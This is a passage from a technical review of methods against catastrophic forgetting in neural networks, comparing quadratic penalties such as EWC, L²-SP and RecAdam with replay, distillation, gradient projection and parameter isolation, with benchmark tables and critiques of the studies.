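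Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, argue that image generators of a common kind come close to this case. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a corrupted image, and it creates new images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. When an image is almost entirely noise, the best prediction is simply a scaled copy of the input, whatever the original picture was. The gradients for different images then lie along nearly the same line in parameter space. With μ as the average gradient, the Fisher matrix is approximately cμμᵀ, and the penalty becomes

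(λ/2) c [μ·(θ − θ*_A)]², where c = E[(μ·g)²] / ‖μ‖⁴

This method stores one vector and one number in addition to the old parameters. In a small model trained on MNIST, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix was typically 10 to 100 times the others. Approximating the matrix by its diagonal gave a relative error close to 1, about the same as replacing it with zeros.

The average gradient is zero at an exact minimum of the loss, so the method relies on training stopping slightly short of one, and the direction it protects may depend on where training stopped. The penalty also does not restrict movement perpendicular to μ, which is safe only if the loss is flat in those directions.

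The new penalty alone did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained networks on sequences of image classes, then measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. In the "replay" rows, the network was also trained to match its predecessor on images the predecessor generated.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal penalty | 128.6 | 86.1 |
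| Rank-1 penalty | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Replay | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal penalty | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay and rank-1 penalty | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Training on all classes together | 23.3 | 11.7 |

Adding the diagonal penalty to replay made the images worse, while adding the rank-1 penalty improved them. Both penalties seem to have had the same λ of 15,000. Since they differ in scale, a smaller λ might have made the diagonal penalty less harmful.

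### A comparison on three benchmarks

Yin and colleagues compared EWC, synaptic intelligence and the Kronecker penalty to test their theory that a more accurate Hessian gives a better result. Each sequence had 20 tasks. The network for the two MNIST tests had two hidden layers of 256 units. The table shows average final accuracy in per cent after 32 passes through each task's data.

| | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR |
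|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.6 | 46.6 | 38.0 |
| EWC | 56.9 | 62.4 | 44.0 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 78.2 | 58.3 | 45.3 |
| Kronecker penalty | 96.0 | 81.9 | 59.9 |
| Multitask training | 96.8 | 97.2 | 62.6 |

The Kronecker penalty was within three points of multitask training on two of the tests but 15 points below it on rotated MNIST. It also took five times as much computing time as EWC on the MNIST tests and ten times as much on Split CIFAR. Yin and colleagues used batches of only ten examples, which makes the extra matrix products an especially large share of the computation.

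EWC did surprisingly badly on permuted MNIST in Yin and colleagues' experiments. The original paper reported that error grew only modestly as tasks accumulated, and Benzing reached 97.1% on ten tasks. Yin and colleagues used twice as many tasks and a network with about a twentieth as many parameters as Benzing's. But these differences can't explain why synaptic intelligence, which also stores one number per parameter, scored 21 points higher than EWC in the same network.

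A penalty that was too weak is a more likely cause. Yin and colleagues used λ = 1 for EWC on permuted MNIST. Benzing's best setting corresponds to λ = 2,000 in the same notation, and the 2025 replication of EWC also needed a much larger value. Different ways of computing the Fisher values could account for part of this gap. Yin and colleagues tuned λ using test accuracy on all tasks, but every value they selected was 1 or 10, which suggests a narrow search. With λ = 10 on rotated MNIST, EWC beat synaptic intelligence.

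The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much a diagonal penalty loses by ignoring interactions. Ritter and colleagues also found that accounting for interactions helps, but their average gain of under three points on five image collections may be more typical of well-tuned methods. In tests where the network doesn't need the task identity, Benzing could also often improve on published accuracies for EWC, synaptic intelligence and even plain fine-tuning by more than ten points by changing the learning rate, the initial weights, the length of training or the preprocessing of the images.

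Longer training had mixed effects. The next table shows how accuracy changed with the number of passes through each task's data.

| | Passes | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Synaptic intelligence | Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 1 | 59.1 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 82.9 |
| Permuted MNIST | 32 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 78.2 | 96.0 |
| Split CIFAR | 1 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 29.9 | 31.6 |
| Split CIFAR | 32 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 59.9 |
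| Split CIFAR | 128 | 30.9 | 37.0 | 43.8 | 53.1 |

On permuted MNIST, more training harmed only plain fine-tuning and EWC, the two methods with the least protection. On Split CIFAR, all four methods had lost accuracy by 128 passes. Yin and colleagues see these losses as support for their theoretical bound. But on rotated MNIST, every method kept improving up to 32 passes. Benzing found that synaptic intelligence also gained from longer training on permuted MNIST, reaching 98% with 200 passes per task instead of 20. Accuracy may therefore drop with more training because the penalty is too weak, and a larger λ could fix that without a better estimate of the curvature.

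## A uniform penalty for pretrained models whose training data are unavailable

EWC needs the source data only once, before training on task B, to compute the Fisher values. But someone who downloads a pretrained model often gets only the weights, because the training data are private or too large to process again. The weights provide the anchor for the quadratic approximation, θ*_A, but not its Hessian.

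Researchers can recover some of the curvature without the original training data. The Fisher formula needs inputs but no labels, so similar public data can replace the originals, and a model that generates text can supply its own samples. French and Chater used random inputs for the same purpose in 2002. The simplest option is to ignore the curvature and penalise movement equally in every parameter.

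### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed this penalty for image networks. They call it L²-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

(α/2)‖θ − θ*_A‖² + (β/2)‖θ_new‖²

The first term covers the weights inherited from the pretrained network. The second covers the new task's output layer, θ_new, which has no pretrained values, so the term pulls it towards zero.

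Ordinary weight decay, the usual penalty in fine-tuning, is (α/2)‖θ‖². It pulls every weight towards zero, so it starts to erode the pretrained values at the first step. Li and colleagues compare the two penalties using a quadratic approximation of the new loss. Along a direction where that loss has curvature h, training with L²-SP ends at

[h/(h + α)] × (best value for task B) + [α/(h + α)] × (pretrained value)

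With weight decay, the second term is zero. Suppose a weight has a pretrained value of 0.8 and task B's best value is 1. If h = α, L²-SP gives 0.9 and weight decay gives 0.5. If task B does not depend on the weight, h is zero. L²-SP leaves the weight at 0.8, while weight decay shrinks it to zero, however much task A depends on it.

The curvature in this formula is that of the loss on the new task, B. A uniform penalty therefore holds weights most firmly where they have little effect on task B, which protects task A without any information about it. The penalty is less suitable for weights that affect both tasks, because it does not depend on how much changing each weight would harm performance on task A.

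Li and colleagues tested the penalty on ResNet-101, a deep image network pretrained on either ImageNet (objects) or Places 365 (scenes). They fine-tuned it on indoor scenes, dog breeds and the 257 object classes of Caltech 256, with 30 to 100 training images per class. To measure forgetting, they restored the original output layer and tested the network on the source task without retraining. The table shows accuracy on the new task and the accuracy lost on the source task, both in percentage points. The Fisher version weights the penalty by Fisher values from the source data, as EWC does.

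| New task | New accuracy: weight decay | L²-SP | L²-SP, Fisher | Source loss: weight decay | L²-SP | L²-SP, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

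The uniform penalty removed most of the forgetting, and using Fisher values reduced it by only about another half point. The comparison with weight decay may overstate the benefit of both penalties, since the decay itself, rather than the new task, could have caused some of the damage in the baseline.

The penalty also raised accuracy on the new task, especially when training images were scarce. Validation accuracy on task B is normally highest with no penalty, but here it was highest with a positive α, so Li and colleagues could choose α without any source data. But they tuned α only for the new task, and a different α might have given the Fisher values a larger advantage in preserving performance on the old one.

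The benefit depends on how close the pretrained weights are to a good solution for the new task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirms that L²-SP beats weight decay on Caltech, but finds that it does worse on image collections that differ a lot from ImageNet. On those collections, applying L²-SP only to the lower layers and ordinary weight decay to the upper ones usually worked better, and left the upper layers freer to specialise.

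### RecAdam's derivation

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, arrived at the same penalty for language models by starting from multitask training. Their method, RecAdam, is a modified Adam optimiser. The derivation begins with a weighted sum of the two losses:

λL_B(θ) + (1 − λ)L_A(θ)

In this formula λ is the new task's share, between 0 and 1. A larger λ means less protection for the source task, the opposite of its role in EWC. Three approximations then replace L_A, the unavailable pretraining loss. The first two are the same as in EWC:

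1. **Laplace.** L_A becomes ½(θ − θ*_A)ᵀH(θ − θ*_A) plus a constant.
2. **Diagonal.** The diagonal Fisher values stand in for H, which gives ½N Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_A,i)², where N is the number of pretraining examples.
3. **Uniform.** A single value F replaces every F_i, which gives ½NF Σ(θ_i − θ*_A,i)².

The product NF is unknown, but it is only one number. Chen and colleagues call it γ and set it by hand, so the source loss becomes

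(γ/2)‖θ − θ*_A‖²

They describe the third step as assuming that each Fisher value is independent of its parameter, but the algebra requires a stronger assumption. If the Fisher values were merely unrelated to how far each weight moves, the uniform penalty would have roughly the right total. However, training follows the penalty's gradient, which should be NF_i(θ_i − θ*_A,i) for each weight, and the uniform penalty gives the right gradient for every weight only if all the F_i are equal.

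The third step discards all information about which weights matter, so only the location of θ*_A remains from the source task. In the two-parameter example, where the curvatures differed by a factor of 100, even the best uniform penalty gave a total loss of 0.835 instead of 0.500. In a real network, replacing EWC with a uniform penalty may do less harm than in this example, because the diagonal is already a poor approximation of the full Fisher matrix.

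### A schedule that ends in plain fine-tuning

Multitask training aims to do well on both tasks, but Chen and colleagues wanted only the best result on the new one. They therefore let λ rise during training:

λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from near 0 to near 1. At step t₀ the two losses have equal weight, and k sets how abrupt the change is. If k is zero, λ stays at ½, while a very large k makes the objective switch at t₀ from the penalty alone to the new loss alone.

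For their main results, Chen and colleagues chose t₀ from values between 100 and 1,000 steps and k from values between 0.05 and 1. With these settings, λ takes between 4 and 88 steps to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The BERT-base runs lasted from 7,800 to 61,360 steps, depending on the task, so the penalty was practically absent for at least 85% of each run. The final objective contains no source term, so nothing in it stops the weights from drifting away from θ*_A.

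In effect, the method holds the body of the network near its pretrained weights for a few hundred steps and then fine-tunes it normally. Neither the penalty nor the schedule applies to the new output layer, so it learns at full speed from the start. Similarly, Ramasesh and colleagues trained only a new output layer for a few passes and found that their image networks forgot less. Some of RecAdam's benefit may come from this early training of the output layer. One could test this by freezing the body for the first few hundred steps and using no penalty.

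### Keeping the penalty outside Adam's rescaling

If the penalty were part of the loss, Adam would divide the penalty's gradient by √v, the running measure of gradient size, as it does with the rest of the loss gradient. A weight with large gradients on the new task would then return towards its pretrained value more slowly than a weight with small gradients. AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, avoids the same problem with weight decay by applying the decay separately from the scaled gradient.

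RecAdam does this with its penalty. Each step is

θ ← θ − η_t[λ(t) α m/(√v + ε) + (1 − λ(t)) γ(θ − θ*_A)]

where m is the average gradient of the new loss, α is now the learning rate, and η_t is a multiplier that can vary the step size over time. Only the first term is rescaled, so the penalty shrinks every weight's displacement by the same fraction.

As a side effect, RecAdam no longer minimises the weighted sum it started from. The two terms in its update cancel where m is proportional to −√v(θ − θ*_A), so it comes to rest where it would under a penalty weighted by √v. That penalty is stricter for weights with large gradients on the new task, which are not necessarily the weights that matter for the source task.

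### Results on GLUE

Chen and colleagues tested RecAdam on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding whose tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. Four of the eight tasks had more than 10,000 training examples and four had fewer. The models were BERT-base, with 108 million parameters, and ALBERT-xxlarge, a later relative of BERT with 235 million. Each task's score is the median of five runs, and the table shows averages of these scores.

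| | Large tasks | Small tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, plain fine-tuning | 90.2 | 77.0 | 83.6 |
| BERT-base, RecAdam | 90.5 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, plain fine-tuning | 93.7 | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, RecAdam | 93.7 | 86.8 | 90.2 |

The preprint gives lower overall averages for BERT-base, 83.2 and 84.3, mainly because its scores on one large task were about three points lower.

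In 2020 the ALBERT result was the best for a single model trained on one task at a time. BERT-base with RecAdam also scored half a point higher than published results for the much larger BERT-large. Most of the gain came from the small tasks, as it did for L²-SP. BERT-base improved most on RTE, a test of logical entailment with 2,500 training examples, where its score rose from 71.1 to 74.4.

These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose t₀ and k for each task using the same development data on which they report the scores. With 20 combinations to choose from, some improvement could arise by chance. But BERT-base also gained 1.0 point on average on the separate test sets, so this selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

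### Starting from random weights

The RecAdam runs in the table started from random weights, while the plain fine-tuning runs started from the pretrained ones. With RecAdam, BERT-base averaged 78.7 on the four small tasks from a random start and 78.3 from the pretrained weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that a random start lets the model search a larger space and escape poor local minima.

The printed update does not multiply the penalty by the learning rate, but a working program presumably does. The experiments used γ = 5,000 and a learning rate of 0.00002. With a multiplier η_t near 1, the printed update would make each weight overshoot its pretrained value by thousands of times the original gap. If the learning rate is included, each early step closes 5,000 × 0.00002 = 0.1 of the gap to θ*_A.

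At that rate, less than 0.01% of the gap is left after 100 steps, the earliest t₀ that Chen and colleagues tried. The new loss hardly affects the body of the network during those steps, because λ(t) starts below 0.01. The penalty therefore returns the model almost to its pretrained weights before the new loss has much effect. This is consistent with their measurements, in which the distance to the pretrained weights fell sharply at the very start of training.

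Starting from random weights is thus mostly an indirect way to load the pretrained model, and it leaves little room for a wider search. The two kinds of run still differ in their output layers and in Adam's running averages, which retain some effects of the random phase. Chance could also explain the 0.4-point lead. On RTE, where the lead was largest, it amounts to about two of the 277 development questions.

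A network that starts from random weights can settle far from the pretrained weights if the penalty is weaker or the new loss is applied at full strength from the first step. Grachten and Chacón used the L²-SP penalty with randomly reinitialised weights in 2017 and, according to Li and colleagues, concluded that it behaved much like training from scratch.

### Tests of what the model still knows

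The GLUE scores measure performance only on the new tasks. To measure forgetting, Chen and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, and found that a smaller k kept the two closer. This result is almost guaranteed, because the penalty is proportional to the square of that distance and a smaller k keeps it active for longer. The GLUE scores also came from models trained with k at the high end of the range, where the penalty disappears early.

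Distance is a poor substitute for the source loss because equally large parameter changes can raise that loss by very different amounts, as in the two-parameter example. Watts and colleagues used a more direct measure, the loss on held-out pretraining data.

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, tested how well RecAdam preserves knowledge from pretraining. They continued pretraining T5, a language model with 737 million parameters, on about 168 million tokens of recent news. They then asked it to complete sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". One set of 17,474 sentences covered facts that do not change, and smaller sets covered facts that were new or had changed since the original pretraining.

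Their main measure divides the drop in score on unchanging facts by the total gain on new and updated ones. A value of 1 means the model loses about one old fact for each fact it gains. RecAdam did better than plain training on this measure, but methods that add new parameters did best in most of the experiments. The ratio can improve because a model learns more or because it forgets less, so it does not separately measure how much the penalty preserved.

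The experiment also shows a case where matching multitask training is the wrong goal. When a footballer changes clubs, the model should replace the old fact, but Jang and colleagues note that training on the old and new text together does not guarantee this, especially if there is far more old text. A uniform penalty hinders this update as much as it hinders forgetting Dante's birthplace.

Yu, Liu and Fung (*AdaptSum*, 2021) found that the penalty can also hold back useful learning. They gave BART, a model that generates text, a second round of pretraining before fine-tuning it to write summaries in six subject areas. They measured summary quality by word overlap with human summaries. Adding RecAdam to the second round raised the average score from 35.8 to 36.6 when that round used news summaries, and from 35.2 to 35.5 when it used a small set of documents from the task itself. The average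 fell from 35.6 to 35.0 when RecAdam was added to a second round on larger collections of text from each subject area.

Yu and colleagues suspect that large collections weaken RecAdam, but the scores for these collections also fit a simpler pattern, in which RecAdam moved every result closer to that of a model with no second round. It lowered the score in the four areas where the second round had helped and raised it in the two where that round had done harm. One would expect this from a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point.

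When the pretrained model then learns several tasks, the uniform penalty can outperform EWC. In *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022) compared the two on sequences of image classes where the network had to infer the task. They first trained networks from random weights on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, adding each penalty to a loss that preserves the old network's predictions. Final accuracy was similar, at 21.6% with the uniform penalty and 22.7% with EWC, compared with 56.2% for multitask training. But when the network was told the task, accuracy on old tasks fell by 15.4 points with the uniform penalty and 7.8 points with EWC.

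When training started from a pretrained network, the order reversed and the uniform penalty did best. One likely reason is that it can protect the pretrained weights during the first task. Without the pretraining data, EWC has no Fisher values until that task ends, and by then the network may have lost some of what it learned in pretraining.

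## Where quadratic penalties fail, and how replay and distillation compare

Quadratic penalties can come close to multitask training when the network knows which task an example belongs to. They fail almost completely when the network must choose among the classes of all tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues measured this in a 2022 comparison, choosing the penalty strength by grid search. The table shows average final accuracy in per cent when the task identity is given, not needed, or must be inferred. The replay method stored 100 images per class.

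| | Split MNIST: given | not needed | inferred | Split CIFAR-100: given | not needed | inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
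| Multitask training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

When the network had to infer the task, EWC scored less than one point above plain fine-tuning on both Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. Replay closed 88% of the gap between plain fine-tuning and multitask training on Split MNIST, and 71% on Split CIFAR-100.

Van de Ven and Tolias found the same pattern on permuted MNIST in their 2019 version of the comparison. When the network had to name both the digit and the permutation, EWC reached 25.0% accuracy and synaptic intelligence 29.3%. Replay of generated images, labelled with the old network's probabilities, reached 96.4%, and multitask training reached 97.6%.

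### Classes that never appear together

Suppose a network learns zeros and ones first, then twos and threes. In the second phase it learns not to label a two as a zero, because every image is a two or a three. But it sees no zeros in that phase, so nothing teaches it not to label a zero as a two. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that penalties fail for this reason. A network can still tell zeros from ones, learn to tell twos from threes, and yet confuse ones with twos.

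An experiment in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) supports this explanation. Farquhar and Gal trained networks on Split MNIST with one output layer for all ten digits. Networks trained with EWC or variational continual learning classified only the latest two digits correctly. When Farquhar and Gal kept the training the same but used only the two outputs for the relevant task at test time, all the methods did well. The networks could still distinguish a zero from a one, but they gave an even higher score to a digit from more recent training.

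In principle, a penalty could prevent this. If the output layer has all ten units from the start, the source loss L_A already includes the missing comparison, because it rises whenever the network mistakes a zero for a two. If the penalty matched L_A exactly, adding it to L_B would be equivalent to training on all the digits together. According to *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, exact Bayesian updating on one Split MNIST task after another should likewise recover the multitask posterior.

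The quadratic approximation loses this part of L_A. After source training, the network might give an image of a zero a 0.001 probability of being a two. The curvature of the loss with respect to the score for "two" is p(1 − p), or about 0.001. Suppose training on task B raises that score by 10 for every image. The quadratic estimate of the increase in loss is ½ × 0.001 × 10², or 0.05. The true loss on the zero rises by 3.1, and the network now gives it a 0.96 probability of being a two.

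If the program adds output units only when new classes arrive, L_A does not include the comparison, so even an exact penalty would not help. Van de Ven and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the two designs. Lesort's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning* (2020), reports a proof that networks trained with penalties cannot learn to distinguish data from different training phases. Such a proof can't apply to a penalty that exactly matches a source loss covering all ten outputs, but the penalties in use are far from exact.

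### Tasks whose solutions are far apart

The penalties also do badly on Split MNIST when every task uses the same two outputs, so missing comparisons between output units are not the only problem. In that setting, EWC scored 63.0% and multitask training scored 98.6%. On ten permuted MNIST tasks with shared outputs, van de Ven and Tolias measured 94.3% for EWC and 97.6% for multitask training. The smaller gap on permuted MNIST is surprising at first, since two scrambled versions of MNIST look less alike than two pairs of digits.

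Farquhar and Gal explain it by how the network responds to the first new images. A new digit often resembles an old one, so the network confidently gives the wrong answer. The network is less confident about a digit with permuted pixels because it has seen nothing similar. They measured this with entropy, which is near zero for a confident prediction. Early in the second task, average entropy was 0.003 for new digits and 0.453 for permuted ones.

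Confident mistakes on the new task produce large gradients, while the penalty's gradient starts at zero. The weights can therefore move far before the penalty's gradient is large enough to counteract the new task's, and by then they may have left the region where the Taylor expansion is accurate.

Farquhar and Gal multiplied the penalty term by 10, 100 and 1,000, and also tried strengthening it only at the start of each task, but neither change improved accuracy significantly. They infer that the penalty's gradient has the wrong direction as well as the wrong size, and no value of λ can correct the direction. They used variational continual learning for these tests, so the result applies to EWC only by analogy.

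Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, tested EWC on nine image collections, including digits, clothing, fruit and house numbers. EWC reduced forgetting when a network trained on nine classes had to learn one more, but failed when a network trained on five had to learn another five. This fits the idea that a larger change moves the weights out of the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate, but adding five classes also brings more new data and more pairs of old and new classes that the network never sees together.

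In control tasks, a penalty strong enough to keep the weights close to their old values can prevent the network from learning new tasks, as it did in the Atari tests by Schwarz and colleagues.

### Tests that make penalties look better

In many early papers, each task had its own output layer. The network then doesn't have to compare classes from different tasks, which penalties handle worst, but this setup requires knowing the task at test time. Farquhar and Gal object that someone who knows the task could usually train a separate network for it. In the 2022 comparison, small separate networks did slightly better than EWC.

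Permuted MNIST also makes penalties look more effective than they are, especially with only two tasks. Pfülb and Gepperth tested two permutations of each of nine datasets and found no catastrophic forgetting in any model, even ordinary networks without protection. Success on that test is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents forgetting.

Tuning with data that would not be available in practice has a larger effect. Pfülb, Gepperth and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic forgetting*, divided the MNIST digits into two groups of five in eight ways. They first chose the network size, learning rates and stopping point by accuracy on all ten digits. EWC reached 89% to 94%, compared with 58% to 69% for an ordinary fully connected network. When they instead chose the network using only the first group and controlled the later training using only the second, EWC failed on these splits, though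 it still worked when the second task added a single digit.

The high scores in the first version show that a network with a penalty can sometimes learn two groups of classes without storing examples for training, but finding the right settings took data from both groups. Pfülb and colleagues set λ to 1 divided by the learning rate for the new task, as in the code from EWC's developers, and report that other values gave similar results.

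Choosing the stopping point with old data can also hide a failure to learn. In three of Pfülb and Gepperth's examples with nine old classes and one new one, accuracy peaked at about 90% at the start of the second phase, because the network recognised the nine old classes but had not yet learned the new one.

Poor tuning can also make penalties look worse than they are. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios (2018)* reports that a uniform penalty, and even ordinary training with the Adagrad optimiser, beat online EWC. Van de Ven and Tolias got much better results for EWC on Split MNIST, when the task identity was given, by using λ values several orders of magnitude larger than researchers usually tried. The large λ makes up for the tiny Fisher values of a confident network. Searching this wider range did not help when the network had to infer the task.

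### Replay keeps examples

Replay mixes old examples into each step of training on the new task. In the version that van de Ven and colleagues tested, the loss during task K is

(1/K) L_new + (1 − 1/K) L_replay

where L_replay is the ordinary loss on a random batch of stored examples. If all tasks are the same size, this approximates the average multitask loss, with a small sample in place of the old data. The sample can estimate the old loss at any θ, however far the weights have moved, whereas a quadratic penalty is reliable only near its anchor. It also brings old and new classes together in the same training step.

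Replay can also lose accuracy on earlier tasks if the network memorises the stored examples without staying accurate on the rest. The buffer held under 2% of the training images for Split MNIST and a fifth of them for Split CIFAR-100. Even with that larger share, replay finished 12 points below multitask training on Split CIFAR-100 when the network had to infer the task.

A buffer can hold more if it stores compressed examples. According to *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (McCaffary, 2021), the REMIND method stores compressed activations from an inner layer, which lets it fit a million examples into the memory that 20,000 raw images would need.

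Generative replay trains a second network to produce images like the old ones and has the old classifier label them, so no real examples are stored. When the task had to be inferred, this method reached 90.4% accuracy on Split MNIST but only 9.7% on Split CIFAR-100, where realistic images are much harder to generate. Generating internal features instead of whole images, along with other changes, raised the CIFAR-100 result to 25.8%.

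*Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* argues that replay might be required for learning new classes one group at a time. The 2022 comparison includes an exception, a method that trains a separate generative model for each class and assigns each test image to the class whose model fits it best. This method needs no replay because it compares classes only at test time. It reached 46.8% on Split CIFAR-100, the closest of any method to multitask training (49.8%).

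### Distillation and function-space penalties keep outputs

Many different weight settings can produce the same outputs, so a method that preserves outputs leaves the weights more freedom than one that preserves the weights themselves. Learning without forgetting saves a copy of the old network and runs it on the new task's images. It then adds a term to the new loss:

−Σ_k q_k(x) log p_k(x)

Here q_k(x) is the old network's probability for class k and p_k(x) is the current network's. The term is smallest when the two are equal. Both networks divide their class scores by 2 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme and gives unlikely classes more influence. Training one network to match another's probabilities is called distillation.

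This method beat EWC in all six columns of the table, although it kept nothing from the old task except the old network. It works only if the new images make the old network use what it learned. Van de Ven and Tolias say this is probably why it did worse than plain fine-tuning on permuted MNIST, where the images of different tasks are unrelated. McCaffary adds that the training time for each new task grows with the number of earlier tasks.

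Function-space penalties choose the inputs on which to preserve the outputs. FROMP (functional regularisation of the memorable past) stores the old images about which the network was least certain. Its penalty for each class is

(τ/2)(m − m*)ᵀK⁻¹(m − m*)

where m lists the current probabilities of that class for the stored images, m* lists the old ones, and τ sets the strength. K is the covariance of these outputs that follows from a Gaussian approximation over the weights. The penalty is still quadratic, but in the outputs rather than the weights.

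On Split MNIST, when the network had to infer the task, FROMP reached 77.4% accuracy. This was far above EWC's 20.6% but below the 88.8% that replay reached with the same number of stored images. FROMP also required too much computation to run on Split CIFAR-100.

In *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization*, Pomponi, Scardapane and colleagues (2019) preserve the activations of the second-to-last layer on stored images. They argue that these activations contain more information than the final outputs, and that preserving them restricts the network less than preserving individual weights.

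### Gradient projection keeps directions

Projection methods change the direction of each update so that it does not harm the old tasks. Let g be the gradient of the new loss and r the gradient of the loss on a batch of stored examples. If g·r is negative, a step that lowers the new loss raises the old one. A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) then replaces g with

g − (g·r / r·r) r

which is perpendicular to r. If g·r is zero or positive, it leaves g alone.

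In the two-parameter example, suppose training on task B has reached (0.1, 0.1). The new gradient is (−0.9, −0.9) and the old one is (1, 0.01). The formula gives about (0.01, −0.89), so y keeps moving towards its new value while x almost stops. But x stays close to 0.1, because the projection prevents further damage without undoing the damage already done.

A-GEM did worse than replay in every setting of the 2022 comparison, with the same stored images. On Split MNIST, when the network had to infer the task, A-GEM reached 65.1% and replay 88.8%. This may be because replay keeps lowering the old loss, while A-GEM only tries to stop it from rising. The original method, GEM, checks each old task separately and solves a small optimisation problem to find an update that harms none of them. Pomponi and colleagues note that this protects the worst-affected task better, but it takes more computation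 and can block useful updates.

Orthogonal gradient descent stores gradients from earlier tasks instead of examples, but each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights. The stored gradients also become outdated as the weights change, just as old Fisher values do.

### Parameter isolation keeps weights

Isolation methods reserve part of the network for each task. If θ_B is the part for task B, training on B minimises L_B over θ_B and leaves the other tasks' parameters unchanged. The simplest version uses a separate network for each task. Progressive networks also add a network for each task, but connect it to the earlier ones so that it can use their features. The total size grows with every task.

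Context-dependent gating keeps the network at a fixed size and switches off a different random subset of hidden units for each task, so that tasks share fewer units. It reached 99.1% accuracy on Split MNIST. On Split CIFAR-100 it reached 69.9%, compared with 76.3% for EWC.

Isolation methods need the task identity to select the right part of the network. With that information, they can compete with replay. In *Continual learning of multiple cognitive functions with a brain-inspired temporal development*, an isolation method called HAT scored 85.0% on a 20-task version of Split CIFAR-100, and a replay method called DER++ scored 86.6%. These scores are not comparable with the much lower ones for networks that have to infer the task identity.

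### Whether avoiding forgetting requires perfect memory

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what a method would need in order never to forget. They judge each task by a pass-or-fail criterion, such as an average loss of at most ε. Let S_t be the set of all parameter values that pass task t. An optimal method must finish every task t with a θ that lies in all the sets so far:

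θ_t ∈ S_1 ∩ S_2 ∩ … ∩ S_t

A method that can always find such a θ can also decide whether the new set overlaps with the intersection of the old ones. For sets with sufficiently complicated shapes, this decision problem is NP-complete. Optimal continual learning is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

Knoblauch and colleagues claim that this applies even to linear models that must predict every example to within ε. Each example gives two linear inequalities, so S_t is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. But if a program stores all the inequalities, linear programming can find a shared solution in polynomial time, so this example does not show that the problem is hard. The problem is more plausibly hard for neural networks, but fitting a single data set is already NP-hard in the worst case, and training usually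 works anyway.

The argument about memory is more informative. Suppose a network has one parameter, currently set to 0.4, and the tasks so far allow any value from 0.2 to 0.7. If the next task allows only values from 0.68 to 0.9, the method needs a record that the old tasks allow 0.7 but not 0.71. Since any task might come next, it can't discard any part of the boundary of the allowed values.

Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. The method must be able to reconstruct at least one representative of every group of equally good solutions that the old tasks still allow. In the one-parameter example, the two numbers 0.2 and 0.7 are enough, so the method doesn't always have to store the data. But in a neural network, the set of acceptable solutions can have a complicated shape, and describing it may take as much memory as storing the data.

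A quadratic penalty replaces that shape with an ellipsoid around the anchor. Replay instead stores examples from the task, which training can use to partly reconstruct the set. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this is why replay tends to do better. The explanation is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorems, which cover only methods that pass every task in every permitted sequence. Replay with a buffer of 100 images per class also lacks perfect memory, yet it reached 88.8% on Split MNIST.

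The theorems also do not show how much accuracy an approximate method must lose, or how hard the problem is when the tasks are related. Even multitask training may not be optimal in this sense, because minimizing the total loss can leave one task's loss above its limit. Some NP-hard problems have fast approximate algorithms with guaranteed accuracy, and Knoblauch and colleagues leave open whether continual learning does too. The bounds of Yin and colleagues are a partial answer for smooth losses and nearby solutions.

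### When a penalty may still be the better choice

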